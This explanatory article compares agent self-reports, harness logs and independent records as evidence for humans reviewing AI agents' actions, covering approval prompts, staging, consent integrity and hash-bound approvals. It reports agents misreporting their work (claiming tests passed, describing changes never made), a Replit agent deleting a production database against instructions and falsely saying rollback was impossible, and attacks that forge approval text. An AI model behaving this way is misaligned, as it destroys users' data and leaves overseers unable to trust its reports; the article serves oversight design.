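# Who should produce the evidence people use to review AI agents' actions

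## What a reviewer of an AI agent sees, and who writes it

An AI agent is a large language model that carries out a task by using software tools. It can run commands in a shell (the text interface for controlling a computer), edit files, query a database or send email. The people who use agents, or who are responsible for them at a company, have to judge what an agent is about to do or has already done. They rarely see the action itself, so they rely on evidence such as a one-sentence explanation, the text of a command, a list of files or a log entry. How far they can trust that evidence depends a good deal on who produced it.

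### From request to log

A language model only produces text, so it needs another program, called the harness, to act for it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that damaged or leaked their users' files, describes how the two interact. The harness gives the model a description of each tool. The model emits a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. The harness executes the call and returns the result, and the model issues the next call, sometimes hundreds of times in one session. Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot all work this way. When they run on someone's own computer, they usually run with that person's privileges, so the agent can delete whatever the person can.

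An invented case will serve from here on. A film editor with a nearly full disk types "free up some space". The agent looks around, finds that the folder `~/video` takes up most of the disk, and settles on removing files that nobody has changed for half a year. In the format that Anthropic, the maker of Claude Code, documents for shell commands, the tool call carries two pieces of text side by side, and the model writes both:

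```
command:      find ~/video -type f -mtime +180 -delete
description:  Clean up old files to free disk space
```

The command deletes all files in `~/video` and its subfolders whose contents last changed more than 180 days ago. They do not go to the trash.

Before the call can run, the harness compares it with its permission rules. Claude Code checks rules that deny first, then rules that require asking the user, then rules that allow, and applies the first match. Anthropic stresses that the harness, not the model, enforces these rules, so written instructions to the agent affect what it attempts but not what the harness allows. An organisation can also add its own checking program at this point, which receives the command, the description, an identifier for the call and the location of the session's transcript.

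If the rules require approval, the editor gets an approval prompt, a request for a person to allow or refuse the action. If the editor allows it, the harness runs the command and passes the output back to the model. If the editor refuses, they can attach a comment, which the model receives as the reason. Either way, the harness adds to the trace, the step-by-step record of the session with its tool calls and results. An organisation has an audit trail if it keeps these records and the approvals so that someone can later establish what happened and who allowed it.

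### Before, in between, or afterwards

With an approval prompt, a person reviews the action before the agent takes it. A raw record still exists, but whoever prepares the reviewer's evidence from it has to work out what the action would do from a proposal, while the agent waits.

Some harnesses also let the user approve a whole plan before the agent starts editing. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes Claude Code's plan mode, in which the agent reads files and writes a plan, and the harness blocks edits until the user accepts it. When accepting the plan, the user can choose to let the agent continue without routine prompts. A user who does this may have reviewed only the agent's own prose.

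With staging, the agent's command runs, but the system keeps the changes separate from the real files until someone reviews them and commits or discards them. Zhong and colleagues built a research filesystem, YoloFS, that works this way. With it, the film editor could see the folder as it would be after the deletion and discard the change if the wrong clips were missing.

Review after the fact is common in programming. Claude Code has a mode that applies file edits in the working folder without asking, and Anthropic suggests it for people who prefer to review the changes afterwards, in their editor or with `git diff`, which compares files with their last saved version. This works because a version-control system such as git still holds the old text. The film editor, who has no backup, would discover the loss in such a review but couldn't repair it.

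### One deletion, five pieces of evidence

Suppose the command matches 214 files. The editor might get any of the following.

| Evidence | What it contains | Who produced it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's sentence | "Clean up old files to free disk space" | The model | The folder, the age limit, the number of files, the fact that nothing goes to the trash |
| The exact command | `find ~/video -type f -mtime +180 -delete` | The model; the harness displays it | Which files match |
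| A dry run | 214 paths with sizes and dates, 61 GB in all, among them `~/video/harbour/raw/clip_0031.mov` | The `find` program, with `-ls` in place of `-delete` | Which files anyone still needs; changes between the listing and the deletion |
| A diff | 214 files removed, none added, none altered | A staging filesystem, or a tool that compares the folder before and after | What the clips contained; an editing project in another folder that no longer opens without them |
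| A log entry | 14:32, shell command as above, approved by user, succeeded, no output | The harness | The names of the deleted files |

The agent's sentence is true but would still mislead the editor. Nobody edits original footage, so the raw files have old modification dates, and an age limit selects the very files that the editor cannot make again. A reader could work this out from the command, but only if they knew that `-mtime` measures when a file was last changed, not when it was last used, and remembered what is in the folder. The dry run (a calculation of what an action would do, without making its effects final) shows the word `raw` in the path.

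The model writes both the command and the description, but the harness executes the command and only displays the description. A wrong description changes nothing on the disk, though it may change the editor's answer. The command is exactly what the harness will run, but a reviewer may still learn very little from reading it. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `cargo build`, the ordinary command for compiling a program in the language Rust, in a project where one of the third-party components is malicious. The build reads the user's SSH key (a login credential) and modifies the shell's configuration, but the person who approves it has seen only an innocuous build command.

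It matters who does a dry run and who reports the result. If the harness runs the listing and displays the output, the editor sees the files that `find` matched. If the agent runs it and writes "about 200 old files, mostly exports", the editor is again relying on the agent's description.

`find` prints nothing when a deletion succeeds, so the log records an empty result, and a person who later searches the log for `clip_0031.mov` will not find it. A diff compares files or data before and after a change, but `git diff` would not help here either, because git compares only the files it tracks and few people keep raw video in git.

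### Text, harness records and records out of reach

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, divide the record of a coding session into the plan the agent stated, the log of the tool calls it executed, and the final message describing its work. The plan and the final message are self-reports, written by the agent that did the work, and they can be plainly wrong. In one incident that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent stated "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. The harness produces the log by recording each call as the agent makes it. As Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich write, "the agent does not compose it", so a reader can use the log to check the plan and the final message.

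An agent that does not write a log may still be able to change or delete it. Claude Code stores its transcripts as plain text in the user's home directory and by default deletes them after 30 days. Anthropic notes that only the operating system's file permissions protect them, and those permissions do not distinguish the user from an agent running with the user's privileges. Claude Code does treat its own `.claude` folders as protected, and in most modes it will not automatically approve a write to them. However, this protection works only if the harness recognises the write, and Zhong and colleagues found that filters on command text miss the same effect in another form. For example, a Python script can delete a file that a rule against `rm`, the usual delete command, was meant to protect. An agent might well delete old transcripts without any intent to hide its actions, simply because it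 was told to free disk space.

The same gap can exist in software that companies build for themselves. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers, includes sample code that writes each approval to what it calls an immutable audit table. The table is in the agent application's own database, and nothing in the sample prevents later code from changing a row.

The remaining kind of evidence is a record in a system to which the agent cannot write, such as a log collector on another machine or an operating-system audit service that runs under an administrator's account. If someone had set up such a service to watch the folder, it would have recorded the 214 file names missing from the harness log, but not the editor's request for disk space. OpenAI (2026) makes this point about its own use of Codex, saying that traditional security logs mostly show that a process started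 or a file changed and leave the security team to work out why. Codex can therefore export its own events, including approval decisions and tool results, to a collector that the organisation runs, though this export is off by default. If the agent cannot write to the collector, it cannot edit the exported copy, but that copy contains only what the harness observed.

Below, "independent record" means a record written by a system the agent does not control. A harness log qualifies to the extent that the agent cannot tamper with it.

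### What products ask about, and what they show

Whether the film editor sees a prompt depends on the product and its settings. Zhong and colleagues compared how six harnesses handle file changes inside the project folder by default. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot asked before a built-in tool wrote to a file, while Codex, OpenCode and Cursor allowed the write without asking.

Shell commands follow different rules. In Manual mode, Claude Code runs read-only commands such as `find` without asking, but it asks before running `find` with `-delete`, even when a standing rule allows `find` commands. In the mode that accepts file edits, it runs `rm` on a file in the working folder without asking, but still asks before running `find` with `-delete`.

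Many users will see neither prompt. On Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, most sessions now start in auto mode, where a second model, a classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. By default, the classifier blocks actions that irreversibly destroy files that existed before the session, such as the editor's footage, and actions that delete files by age in shared temporary folders. Anthropic warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety and does not replace review of sensitive operations.

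Whether Codex needs approval depends mainly on where it acts. Under its Auto preset, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent can edit files and run commands inside the workspace without asking, but needs approval to edit files outside it or to use the network. If the editor had started Codex in `~/video` with that preset, the deletion would run with no prompt. OpenAI recommends the preset only for folders under version control, and a read-only setting for others. The workspace also includes temporary directories such as `/tmp`, so Codex can run an age-based clean-up there without asking, while Claude Code's classifier blocks it by default. For connected apps, a destructive call always requires approval, provided that the tool's own description marks it as destructive.

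According to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, Visual Studio Code runs common read-only commands automatically but asks for approval before running risky ones such as `rm`. Microsoft calls this automatic approval a convenience, not a security boundary. It also offers a setting in which a language model judges each tool call and refers only those it does not approve to the user. Codex can likewise send its approval requests to a reviewer agent. All three vendors offer a way for a model to answer approval prompts, partly because people tire of them.

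The prompts are short. Anthropic's published example has a title, the description "Run the test suite", the command `npm test`, a notice that the command requires approval, and four options, one of which allows all commands of that form in future. Microsoft's reviewer sees the tool's name and its input parameters. For the film editor, those are the first two rows of the table.

Advice to developers sets a higher standard. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* calls it a common mistake to show reviewers only the proposed action, without the reasoning, the data behind it or the potential consequences, because review then becomes a formality. AWS also recommends recording who approved what, and the times of the request and the answer. Cloudflare tells developers to show "exactly what the action will do, including all arguments", but the arguments don't always show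 what an action will do. With a deletion by age, the editor could read every argument and still not know that the harbour footage was about to be deleted.

The agent is the obvious source for the reasoning that AWS asks for, while other software could work out the consequences. There are three broad views about which of these a reviewer should depend on. The first is that the agent should explain itself, since it can connect an action to its purpose in words that a person has time to read. The second is that systems outside the agent should record its actions and preview their effects, since the agent's own account is a poor check on it. The third is that people should review much less than they do now, and that the effort should go into making actions reversible, so that the editor can get the footage back.

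## The case for the agent's own account

Suppose the film editor's agent had written a fuller description before asking to run its command:

> I want to delete 214 files (61 GB) from `~/video`. Nobody has changed them for at least 180 days, so I assumed you no longer need them. I haven't checked whether an editing project still uses them or whether you have a backup.

The editor could refuse this within seconds because they would see that the assumption is wrong for raw footage. Neither the exact command nor a list of 214 paths contains that assumption. People who want agents to explain themselves have this sort of account in mind, and they would put the effort into getting agents to write it reliably.

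### What a log leaves out

A log records that `find` ran with `-delete`, but not why. A reviewer needs to know the purpose to judge whether an action fits the request, because the same command would be fine in a folder of old exports that the editor had asked the agent to clear.

This problem arises in pull requests, where a project's maintainers review proposed code changes and a written description of them before merging. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), a study of pull requests by agents, includes one that maintainers closed because the changes missed the performance bottlenecks that mattered, although they were technically correct and nothing in the diff would have looked wrong. Only 2.2% of rejections, however, were due to agents working on the wrong problem or making unwanted changes.

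Reviewers say they want to know the purpose of a change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 software practitioners from 31 countries, few of whom treated AI authorship as a reason to reject a change outright. Their willingness to review depended on a clear rationale, a limited scope, evidence of testing beyond the project's automatic checks, and someone who would answer questions and maintain the code later. An agent's explanation can supply the rationale, but respondents also wanted a person to take responsibility for the change.

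The agent's own account is also shorter than the full trace. In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, the agent took a median of 59 actions, and its final report made a median of four claims, few enough for a reviewer to read. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) points out that a reviewer with the full trace has to work out by hand which events bear on a given conclusion, and this takes longer as sessions grow.

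An agent's own account can also report what it assumed, skipped or failed to test. A log doesn't record assumptions, though it can reveal skipped work to a reviewer who knows what the agent was meant to do. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, could tell from transcripts which files an agent had never opened because they had a list of the files it was meant to review. Someone who comes back to a finished session often has no such list, and depends on the agent to say what it skipped.

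The argument from purpose is weaker if an agent's stated purpose isn't the real cause of its action, and it may not be. Earlier research cited by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that a model's stated reasoning can differ from the process that produced its answer. A reviewer can still use the stated purpose as grounds to refuse an action if the action doesn't serve that purpose or the user never asked for it. This won't help when a harmful action comes with a purpose that sounds right.

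### What developers looked at

In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) observed 19 professional developers using the agent in Cursor, a code editor, with the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In sessions of about an hour, the developers worked on 33 open issues in projects they had already contributed to, and sent the agent 269 prompts. They thought aloud while the researchers recorded their screens. Cursor showed them the agent's steps as it ran, a diff of the proposed edits, and usually an explanation at the end.

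Participants followed the run live for 84% of prompts, and for 23% of prompts they did no other checking. When the agent had changed code, they reviewed the diff after 67% of responses and the agent's explanation after 31%. In a questionnaire afterwards, they ranked detailed explanations of changes as the least important of the tool's features. The three participants who had used Cursor before read explanations even less often than the others, with no apparent effect on their success.

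These numbers weaken the argument from brevity, since participants often skipped the agent's summary. Five complained about wordy explanations. One missed a documentation link in a long response and searched the web for it.

However, these developers needed an explanation less than most reviewers do. They had picked the issue, they knew the project, and they had usually just watched the agent work. Someone reviewing a job that ran overnight has only part of that knowledge. The researchers' category of "following live" was also broad, since it included waiting for the agent to finish. All participants worked at one company, which was promoting AI products, and most were new to such agents. Kumar and colleagues caution against broad generalisation, and the model is now old. The study shows what people chose to look at, which may differ from what helps them decide correctly.

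One participant did run into the problem of purpose, saying of a fix that "it works, but its not really what I want".

### Descriptions of pull requests

Maintainers who review a pull request usually did not watch the agent work, so the description matters more to them. In *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) analysed 33,596 pull requests by five agents. They measured eleven features, including description length, the use of headings and lists, and the number of polite phrases and emojis.

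Codex used headings and lists most. Maintainers merged 82.6% of its pull requests, and the median time to merge or close one was 0.02 hours (about a minute). GitHub Copilot wrote long descriptions with many code blocks and drew the most comments per pull request. Its merge rate was 43.0%, and its median time was 13 hours. Across the agents, more structured pull requests were associated with faster responses. But Codex also made smaller changes, and Watanabe and colleagues present all of these findings as associations, not causes.

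None of the eleven features depends on whether the description is true. Engagement and merge rates don't measure accuracy either, because a maintainer may merge good code with a false description or reject bad code with an accurate one. Often there is no sign that anyone checked. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61.38% of agent-written pull requests in popular projects had no recorded review, though some maintainers may have looked without leaving a comment.

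*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) provides the most favourable evidence on accuracy. It used language models to score how close each description was in meaning to its diff. On one measure, agents averaged 0.94 and humans 0.93, and the study concludes that agents' descriptions are generally coherent with their code. But a description can be on the right subject and still contain a false statement. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) tried a similar method with a different model, and human annotators agreed with only 8.3% of the mismatches the method flagged.

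Gong and colleagues preferred a simpler score built from three checks:

```
score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type
```

The scope check measures whether the description's length suits the amount of code changed. The file-type check tests whether the agent changed the kinds of file it mentions, such as tests, and the last check compares the wording with the type of task. Of 23,247 pull requests, 406 (1.7%) scored below the cut-off of 0.61. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for Copilot. In a human-labelled sample, the score caught only 55% of the clearly misaligned descriptions, so the real share of misaligned descriptions is probably somewhat higher.

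The researchers also read 432 pull requests whose descriptions were partly or wholly wrong. In 45.4% of them the agent described changes it had not made, and in 22.0% it left out significant changes it had made. Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests below the cut-off, compared with 80.0% of the rest. Reviewers may be noticing bad descriptions, but some of the gap probably comes from unfinished pull requests with placeholder text, which few maintainers would merge anyway.

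A low error rate here is encouraging, though it covers only statements that someone can check against the code. A reviewer cannot confirm from a diff, for example, that the agent ran the tests.

### Making the account checkable

The main objection to relying on the agent's account is that the party under review wrote it. If the model misread a test result, its summary may well repeat the mistake. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found a false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports it sampled. Training can make this problem worse. The paper warns that an evaluator who accepts claims of success without checking the records rewards the report instead of the work.

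Defenders of the agent's account can reply that reviewers don't have to trust a claim they can check. A historian with a stake in the outcome can still be useful if good footnotes let readers check the claims. Several groups have built similar ways for reviewers to check what agents say.

In *TRACER*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) train an agent to write its own account of the evidence behind its answers. The agent answers questions about images using tools, and each tool call gets an identifier, such as `OCR_1` for a text-recognition call. For each sentence of its answer, the agent names the call it relied on, the relevant part of the result, and whether the sentence quotes that part, condenses it or draws an inference from it. A checker then tests whether the call exists, whether the cited evidence is authentic, and whether it supports the sentence in the way the agent stated.

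During training, these checks decide the agent's reward:

```
reward = answer × trace × (w0 + w1 × share of tool calls cited)
```

Here `answer` is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, `trace` is 1 only if every footnote passes every check, and `w0` and `w1` are fixed weights. A single fabricated footnote therefore reduces the whole reward to zero, even if the answer is right. On 2,550 test questions, this training raised footnote accuracy from 77.5% to 93.6% and answer accuracy from 73.6% to 78.2%. The answers in the dataset averaged only 2.4 sentences, so the result may not apply to a long coding session.

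For coding agents, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest linking different kinds of claims to different evidence. A claim about an action, such as "I edited the settings file", should link to the tool call that did it. A claim about an outcome should link to the action that verified it. In one session the agent reported "All tests pass", but the log held only file reads and text searches through the test files, and no test had run. An interface could mark such a claim as unverified. When an agent says it did not touch something, software can search the log for any call that did.

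In the film editor's case, the figure of 214 files could link to a listing, and software could confirm that the agent never opened a project file. The assumption about old files has no tool result to link to, but the editor can judge it from what they know about their own footage.

Links only help readers check what the agent includes in its report. A report can have perfect footnotes and still not mention that the backup check is missing. In tests by Smyth and colleagues, 80.4% of incomplete reviews hid the gap or falsely claimed full coverage. For this reason, some researchers train models to disclose their failures.

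A model that admits to a shortcut may lose reward for the task. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) addresses this by rewarding honesty separately. After the model answers, it is asked for a "confession", a report on whether it followed its instructions. The researchers reward the confession only for honesty, and its content does not change the reward for the answer. When their model, a version of GPT-5, had lied or left out shortcomings in its answer, it often admitted this in the confession, and training improved its honesty modestly.

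In a related experiment, *Spilling the Beans* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to make occasional factual mistakes and admit them when asked. When the model was then given tasks with a hidden objective, it tended to confess the objective under questioning, even though its instructions pressed it not to. So honesty about small errors carried over to something more serious. In both designs, however, the model admits things only after someone asks, so a harness would have to ask every time and show the reviewer the answer.

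### Who does the linking

A footnote adds the claim that the cited record supports the sentence. If the agent adds the footnotes itself, it can cite a real tool result that doesn't support what it wrote. A program can easily check that a tool call exists, but deciding whether the result supports the sentence takes judgement.

Kim and colleagues give the job to a second agent. Their system, LEDGER, runs alongside an ordinary Codex session and copies the transcript. Fixed code turns the transcript into records, which a tracer agent groups. The tracer also links claims to the commands, files and checks behind them, so a reviewer can start from a conclusion and follow the links back. Kim and colleagues say that the links are the tracer's interpretation, while the records don't depend on it. They demonstrate the system on two example sessions, too few to show how often the tracer gets a link wrong.

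Other results suggest that this varies a great deal. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model decide whether the log supported an agent's claims. On a sample of 99, the model accepted 67% and a person accepted 36%. They drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. Yang and colleagues, using sessions from the same public collection, did much better with a detector built on GPT-6 Astra. It scored 93% on a measure that combines missed problems with false alarms, about 13 points more than the same model scored when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. The newer model and the detailed guidance may both have helped. A separate model can do this work, but someone has to test it against human judgement first.

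The trusted program that runs the agent can also make the link. In *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), this program records where a claim appears in the agent's output, which passage of which document version it cites, and the sequence of events that came before it. The program then computes a single digital fingerprint from these records. If anyone later moves the claim to another run or swaps the source, the fingerprint no longer matches. This method detected 1,275 of 1,280 such substitutions. Storing citations and logs separately under a shared run number exposed only 23% of claims moved to another run, compared with 99% for the joint fingerprint.

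A valid receipt shows only that its parts belong together, so the passage may still not support the claim. When the system tested support with a simple word-overlap test, it accepted all 16 claims that the researchers had worded to fool it. A stricter test still accepted 7.3% of unsupported claims in a larger trial.

The receipts are also reliable only if the program that records the events does so faithfully, which Hu and colleagues state as an assumption. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such systems, similarly notes that readers can trust traces without protection against tampering only as much as they trust whoever holds them. The agent can still write the account, but a reviewer needs an independent record to check it.

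## The case for evidence produced outside the agent

Most institutions already follow the rule that someone under review should not write the record others use to review them. People who want independent evidence about AI agents start from this rule. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares agents to company managers, whose shareholders have financial audits as well as the company's own reports.

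UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* describe an incident from July 2025. An agent on the coding platform Replit erased a live database with records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then said that a rollback was impossible, but restoring the data worked. According to the slides, the agent's own account was the only record. A user who believed it would have given up on recoverable data.

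### Signatures, wallets and proofs

The designers of digital signatures faced a similar problem in the 1990s. Someone who signs a contract on a computer approves a sequence of bits, but sees only the text that software draws on the screen. If malicious software changes only one of these, the person signs something they haven't read. The requirement that the two match is known as "what you see is what you sign", or WYSIWYS. Josang and Alfayyadh argued in *Robust WYSIWYS* (2008) that signing on an ordinary computer is untrustworthy in principle, because it is extremely difficult to tell whether the machine is working as it should. Their method for ensuring a match works directly only for plain text documents.

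Hardware wallets, small devices that hold the keys to someone's cryptocurrency, have their own screens. As Weng (2026) explains in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, a secure chip sends the transaction details straight to that screen. Malicious software on the owner's computer cannot change what the owner reads before confirming.

Proof-carrying code, also from the 1990s, lets the untrusted party write the evidence. Whoever supplies a program also supplies a formal proof that it obeys a stated safety policy, and a simple checker on the recipient's machine tests the proof. If someone tampers with the program or the proof, the check normally fails, and any altered program that still passes also obeys the policy. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, describe the idea behind this as "do not trust the producer; check its evidence".

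An agent can therefore supply evidence that another program can check, as an exception to the rule about authorship. The footnotes that Yu and colleagues trained an agent to write depend on the same idea. But a proof requires a precise policy. "Write nothing outside this folder" might be precise enough, but "delete only what the editor no longer needs" is not.

Guo and colleagues apply this reasoning to coding agents. They class both the agent's summary and test output from its own session as testimony, and call evidence "grounded" only if the reviewer's side ran the check itself. This is stricter than requiring that a test really ran, because even if the harness recorded a genuine pass, a test the agent wrote may miss the same cases as its code.

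Chan and colleagues consider who else could keep records of an agent's actions. The company that runs the agent can see all of its inputs and outputs. The provider of a tool sees only the requests to its own service, but it can observe what those requests led to. An email provider, for example, couldn't tell how the agent made an attachment, but could record which message went out and to whom.

### Consent integrity

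Weng applies the signature requirement to approval prompts. Security researchers have already shown that attackers can forge the approval text that an agent writes. Weng calls the missing safeguard consent integrity, and proposes to provide it with a mediator, a program outside the agent that intercepts each action just before it takes effect. A system has consent integrity if it meets four conditions for every consequential action:

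1. Truthful rendering: the mediator works out what to show the person from the action itself, and ignores what the agent wrote about it.
2. Faithfulness: the prompt includes the facts about the action that matter for security. Weng lists sending data over the network (and where to), running downloaded code, reading passwords or keys, irreversible destruction, gaining extra privileges, and writing outside the agent's workspace. The mediator has to find these facts even if the command disguises them.
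3. Trusted path: the person reads and answers the prompt through a channel that the agent cannot draw on, cover up or answer.
4. Binding: an approval for one action never allows a different action to run.

With such a system, the film editor would see in the prompt that the command permanently deletes files in `~/video`. The prompt could still include the agent's sentence about cleaning up old files, labeled as untrusted.

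No system can fully meet the faithfulness condition, because no analysis can correctly predict the behaviour of every possible program. A hardware wallet only has to display details such as an amount and a recipient, but an agent may ask to run a compiled program whose effects the mediator can't always determine.

Weng therefore also defines a weaker version, which depends on how good the mediator's analyser is. The mediator must show every security fact the analyser can reliably extract. If the analyser can't classify an action, the mediator must mark it as uninspectable or high-risk. The requirements for truthful rendering, the trusted path and binding don't change. The goal is to prevent "silent approval bypasses", where a security-relevant action runs although the mediator showed neither the relevant fact nor a warning. A weak analyser would produce many unhelpful warnings but would not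 present a dangerous action as safe.

### Tying an approval to one action

Weng's prototype enforces binding with a hash, a digital fingerprint like the one in Hu and colleagues' receipts. The same data always gives the same short string, and it is practically impossible to find different data that gives it too. The mediator stores the hash of the action that the person approved, and computes it again just before execution:

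```
approved_hash = hash(action shown to the editor)

just before execution:
    if hash(action about to run) == approved_hash: run it
    otherwise: refuse
```

If the agent changed the age limit from 180 days to 30 after the editor's approval, the hashes would differ and the mediator would reject the change. Weng tried three substitutions, and the prototype rejected all of them. Weng treats this as a demonstration that the code works, not as an empirical finding.

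A hash of the command text would not be enough for the film editor, because `find` works out which files match when it runs. The same command could delete 214 files now and 220 tomorrow. The UT Austin slides address this by binding an approval to an exact effect in an exact state. In their example, an agent prepares to publish a make-up quiz. The hash covers the course, student, opening and closing times, and questions, as well as the preconditions that nobody has attempted the quiz and that it is still unpublished.

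The approval names the approver and expires after 15 minutes. It contains a random number that the system accepts only once, so nobody can reuse the approval. The system rechecks the preconditions just before acting, and if anything has changed, it stops and prepares a new request. In the editor's case, the hash could cover the 214 paths with their sizes and dates. The system could then delete exactly those files without repeating the search.

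### What the prototype missed and what it interrupted

Weng tested the analyser on two collections of commands that other people had compiled. One is a community catalogue of ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs, and the other contains examples of normal use for 6,503 tools.

| Result | Misuse catalogue | Ordinary commands |
|---|---|---|
| Commands tested | 1,330 | 28,798 |
| Prompt naming a specific danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |
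| Prompt marking the command as uninspectable | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| No prompt | 10.0% | 4.1% |

The prototype flagged 90% of the misuse, but for most of those commands the reviewer would have learned only that the mediator couldn't interpret the action. They would have got the same message for 87.0% of ordinary commands. The prototype also let a larger share of the misuse than of the ordinary commands through without a prompt. That difference arises partly because the collections cover different programs, but it suggests that reviewers can learn little from this prototype's prompts about whether a command is dangerous.

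Both error rates depend on the prototype's trust list, which contains the programs it allows to run without a prompt if it finds no danger. Every misuse command that passed silently used a program on this list. If Weng removed programs from it, their misuse would no longer pass silently, but the mediator would also interrupt people for harmless uses of those programs. People who see that many prompts tend to approve them out of habit. Adding programs would reduce the interruptions but let more misuse through.

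Better analysis helps somewhat. When Weng improved detection of writes outside the workspace and attempts to read credentials, the share of misuse that passed silently fell from 15.0% to 10.0%. But Weng argues that a mediator that only inspects actions as they leave the agent can't escape the trade-off, and compares the work of improving it to a treadmill. Doing much better might require more detailed monitoring of programs while they run.

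The 87.0% figure probably overstates how often a real user would see such a warning. Thousands of the tools in the collection are rarely needed, while an agent in a coding session may run the same few dozen programs repeatedly, and an organisation could write careful rules for those. Weng did not measure this, and the prototype ran against a program that imitated a compromised agent, not against a commercial product.

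The prototype includes the analyser, the prompt text and the binding check. Weng assumed the rest of the design: that every consequential action passes through the mediator, and that the agent can't tamper with the prompt or answer it. If an agent could reach the disk by another route, the deletion would bypass the analyser. No people took part in the tests, so the results don't show whether anyone would understand the prompts or make better decisions with them.

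Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, built a trusted display, one of the parts Weng had assumed, for an agent that operates a web browser. Their system reads the recipient and amount directly from the form the agent is about to submit. It shows them in the browser's own interface, where a web page cannot draw, and makes the refuse button the most prominent. After the person approves, it compares the outgoing request with what they saw and aborts if the recipient or amount has changed.

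The trials covered five models and 24 tasks, 13 of which contained attacks. Attacks succeeded in 78% of trials without a confirmation prompt, in 72% with a conventional one, and in none with the new one. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. However, a fixed rule stood in for the user and refused every action the system marked as high-risk. The trials therefore show that the system can detect such attacks, but not that a busy user would heed its warnings. Web forms are also easier to explain than shell commands, because people already understand what a recipient and an amount are.

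### Making events readable

One objection to independent evidence is that few people can interpret the low-level events that outside systems observe. Weng accepts this, and calls the gap between these events and what they mean to people the core technical problem. In Weng's view, older signature systems didn't have this problem, because a contract already means something to the person signing it.

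In *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues call the phrase "what you see is what you sign" intrinsically wrong, because signers never see the bits they sign. They see one possible representation of those bits, which depends on the software. The paper suggests requiring that the signer's display and the recipient's display always have the same meaning. So even a contract needs some trusted interpretation, and an agent's command needs much more, because it can start a whole series of programs. Staging avoids part of this interpretation by letting the command run and showing the changes it made.

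A prompt can also describe a single action accurately without showing the user what is wrong with it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The user allows the tool and the recipient, and the file name looks normal. Weng's mediator could report the tool, recipient and file name truthfully, and the user might still approve sending the raw rows.

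Hossain and colleagues built a prompt that takes earlier steps into account. A monitor outside the agent tracks where each file's contents came from. When the agent writes a file, the monitor treats the file as possibly containing material from every source the agent used to make it. The prompt can then show that the attachment was "built from raw invoice rows", next to the user's original instruction. If the monitor lacks the evidence to judge an action, it reports the result as unknown, much as Weng's mediator would.

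In a test of four approval prompts, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about actions proposed by an AI agent. Half of the actions broke the user's instructions. Participants approved 55.0% of these when they saw a short description, 43.3% when they also saw the action's exact arguments, and 32.5% when the original instruction and a full log were added. They approved 24.2% when the prompt organised the same facts around the consequence of the action, though this last improvement could be due to chance.

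People can apparently make some use of a record of events, even one in plain chronological order. But they took a median of 38.6 seconds per decision with the log, compared with 16.3 seconds with the short description. The tasks also had at most 12 steps, far fewer than a typical coding session in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study, and organisation may matter more in a longer log.

Even short, accurate information doesn't help people who don't read it closely. Some banks text customers the details of a transfer and a code to confirm it. If malicious software on the customer's computer has changed the destination, the message shows the wrong account number, which the customer should notice. *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization*, by AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, examines this kind of check. Finextra's *SMS banking passwords fail to stop hackers*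 reports that attacks succeeded in 21% of cases when at least five digits were wrong, and fooled 61% of people when only one was. The film editor could also overlook the word `raw` in a list of 214 paths. Weng says explicitly that consent integrity guarantees that the presentation is accurate, not that anyone will understand it.

### Finding the purpose

A record of events doesn't usually explain why the agent acted. Chan and colleagues make a related distinction between visibility, which includes information about how an agent is used and by whom, and explainability, which concerns why a system produced a particular output. Their proposals are about visibility.

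However, an outside system can often show what the user wanted, because the harness has the original request. Hossain and colleagues quote the user's restriction word for word in their prompt. Irshad and colleagues compare the recipient and amount with the user's instruction, and raise the risk level if the user never mentioned them. They use a simple text match, which can raise a false alarm when the user described a recipient in other words. For the film editor, a mediator could display "free up some space" beside the proposed deletion, with a note that the request did not mention `~/video`.

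It could not show the agent's assumption about old files, which the editor can learn only from the agent. Weng's design allows for this by letting the agent's text appear in the prompt, as long as the mediator labels it and doesn't rely on it.

### Trusting the outside system

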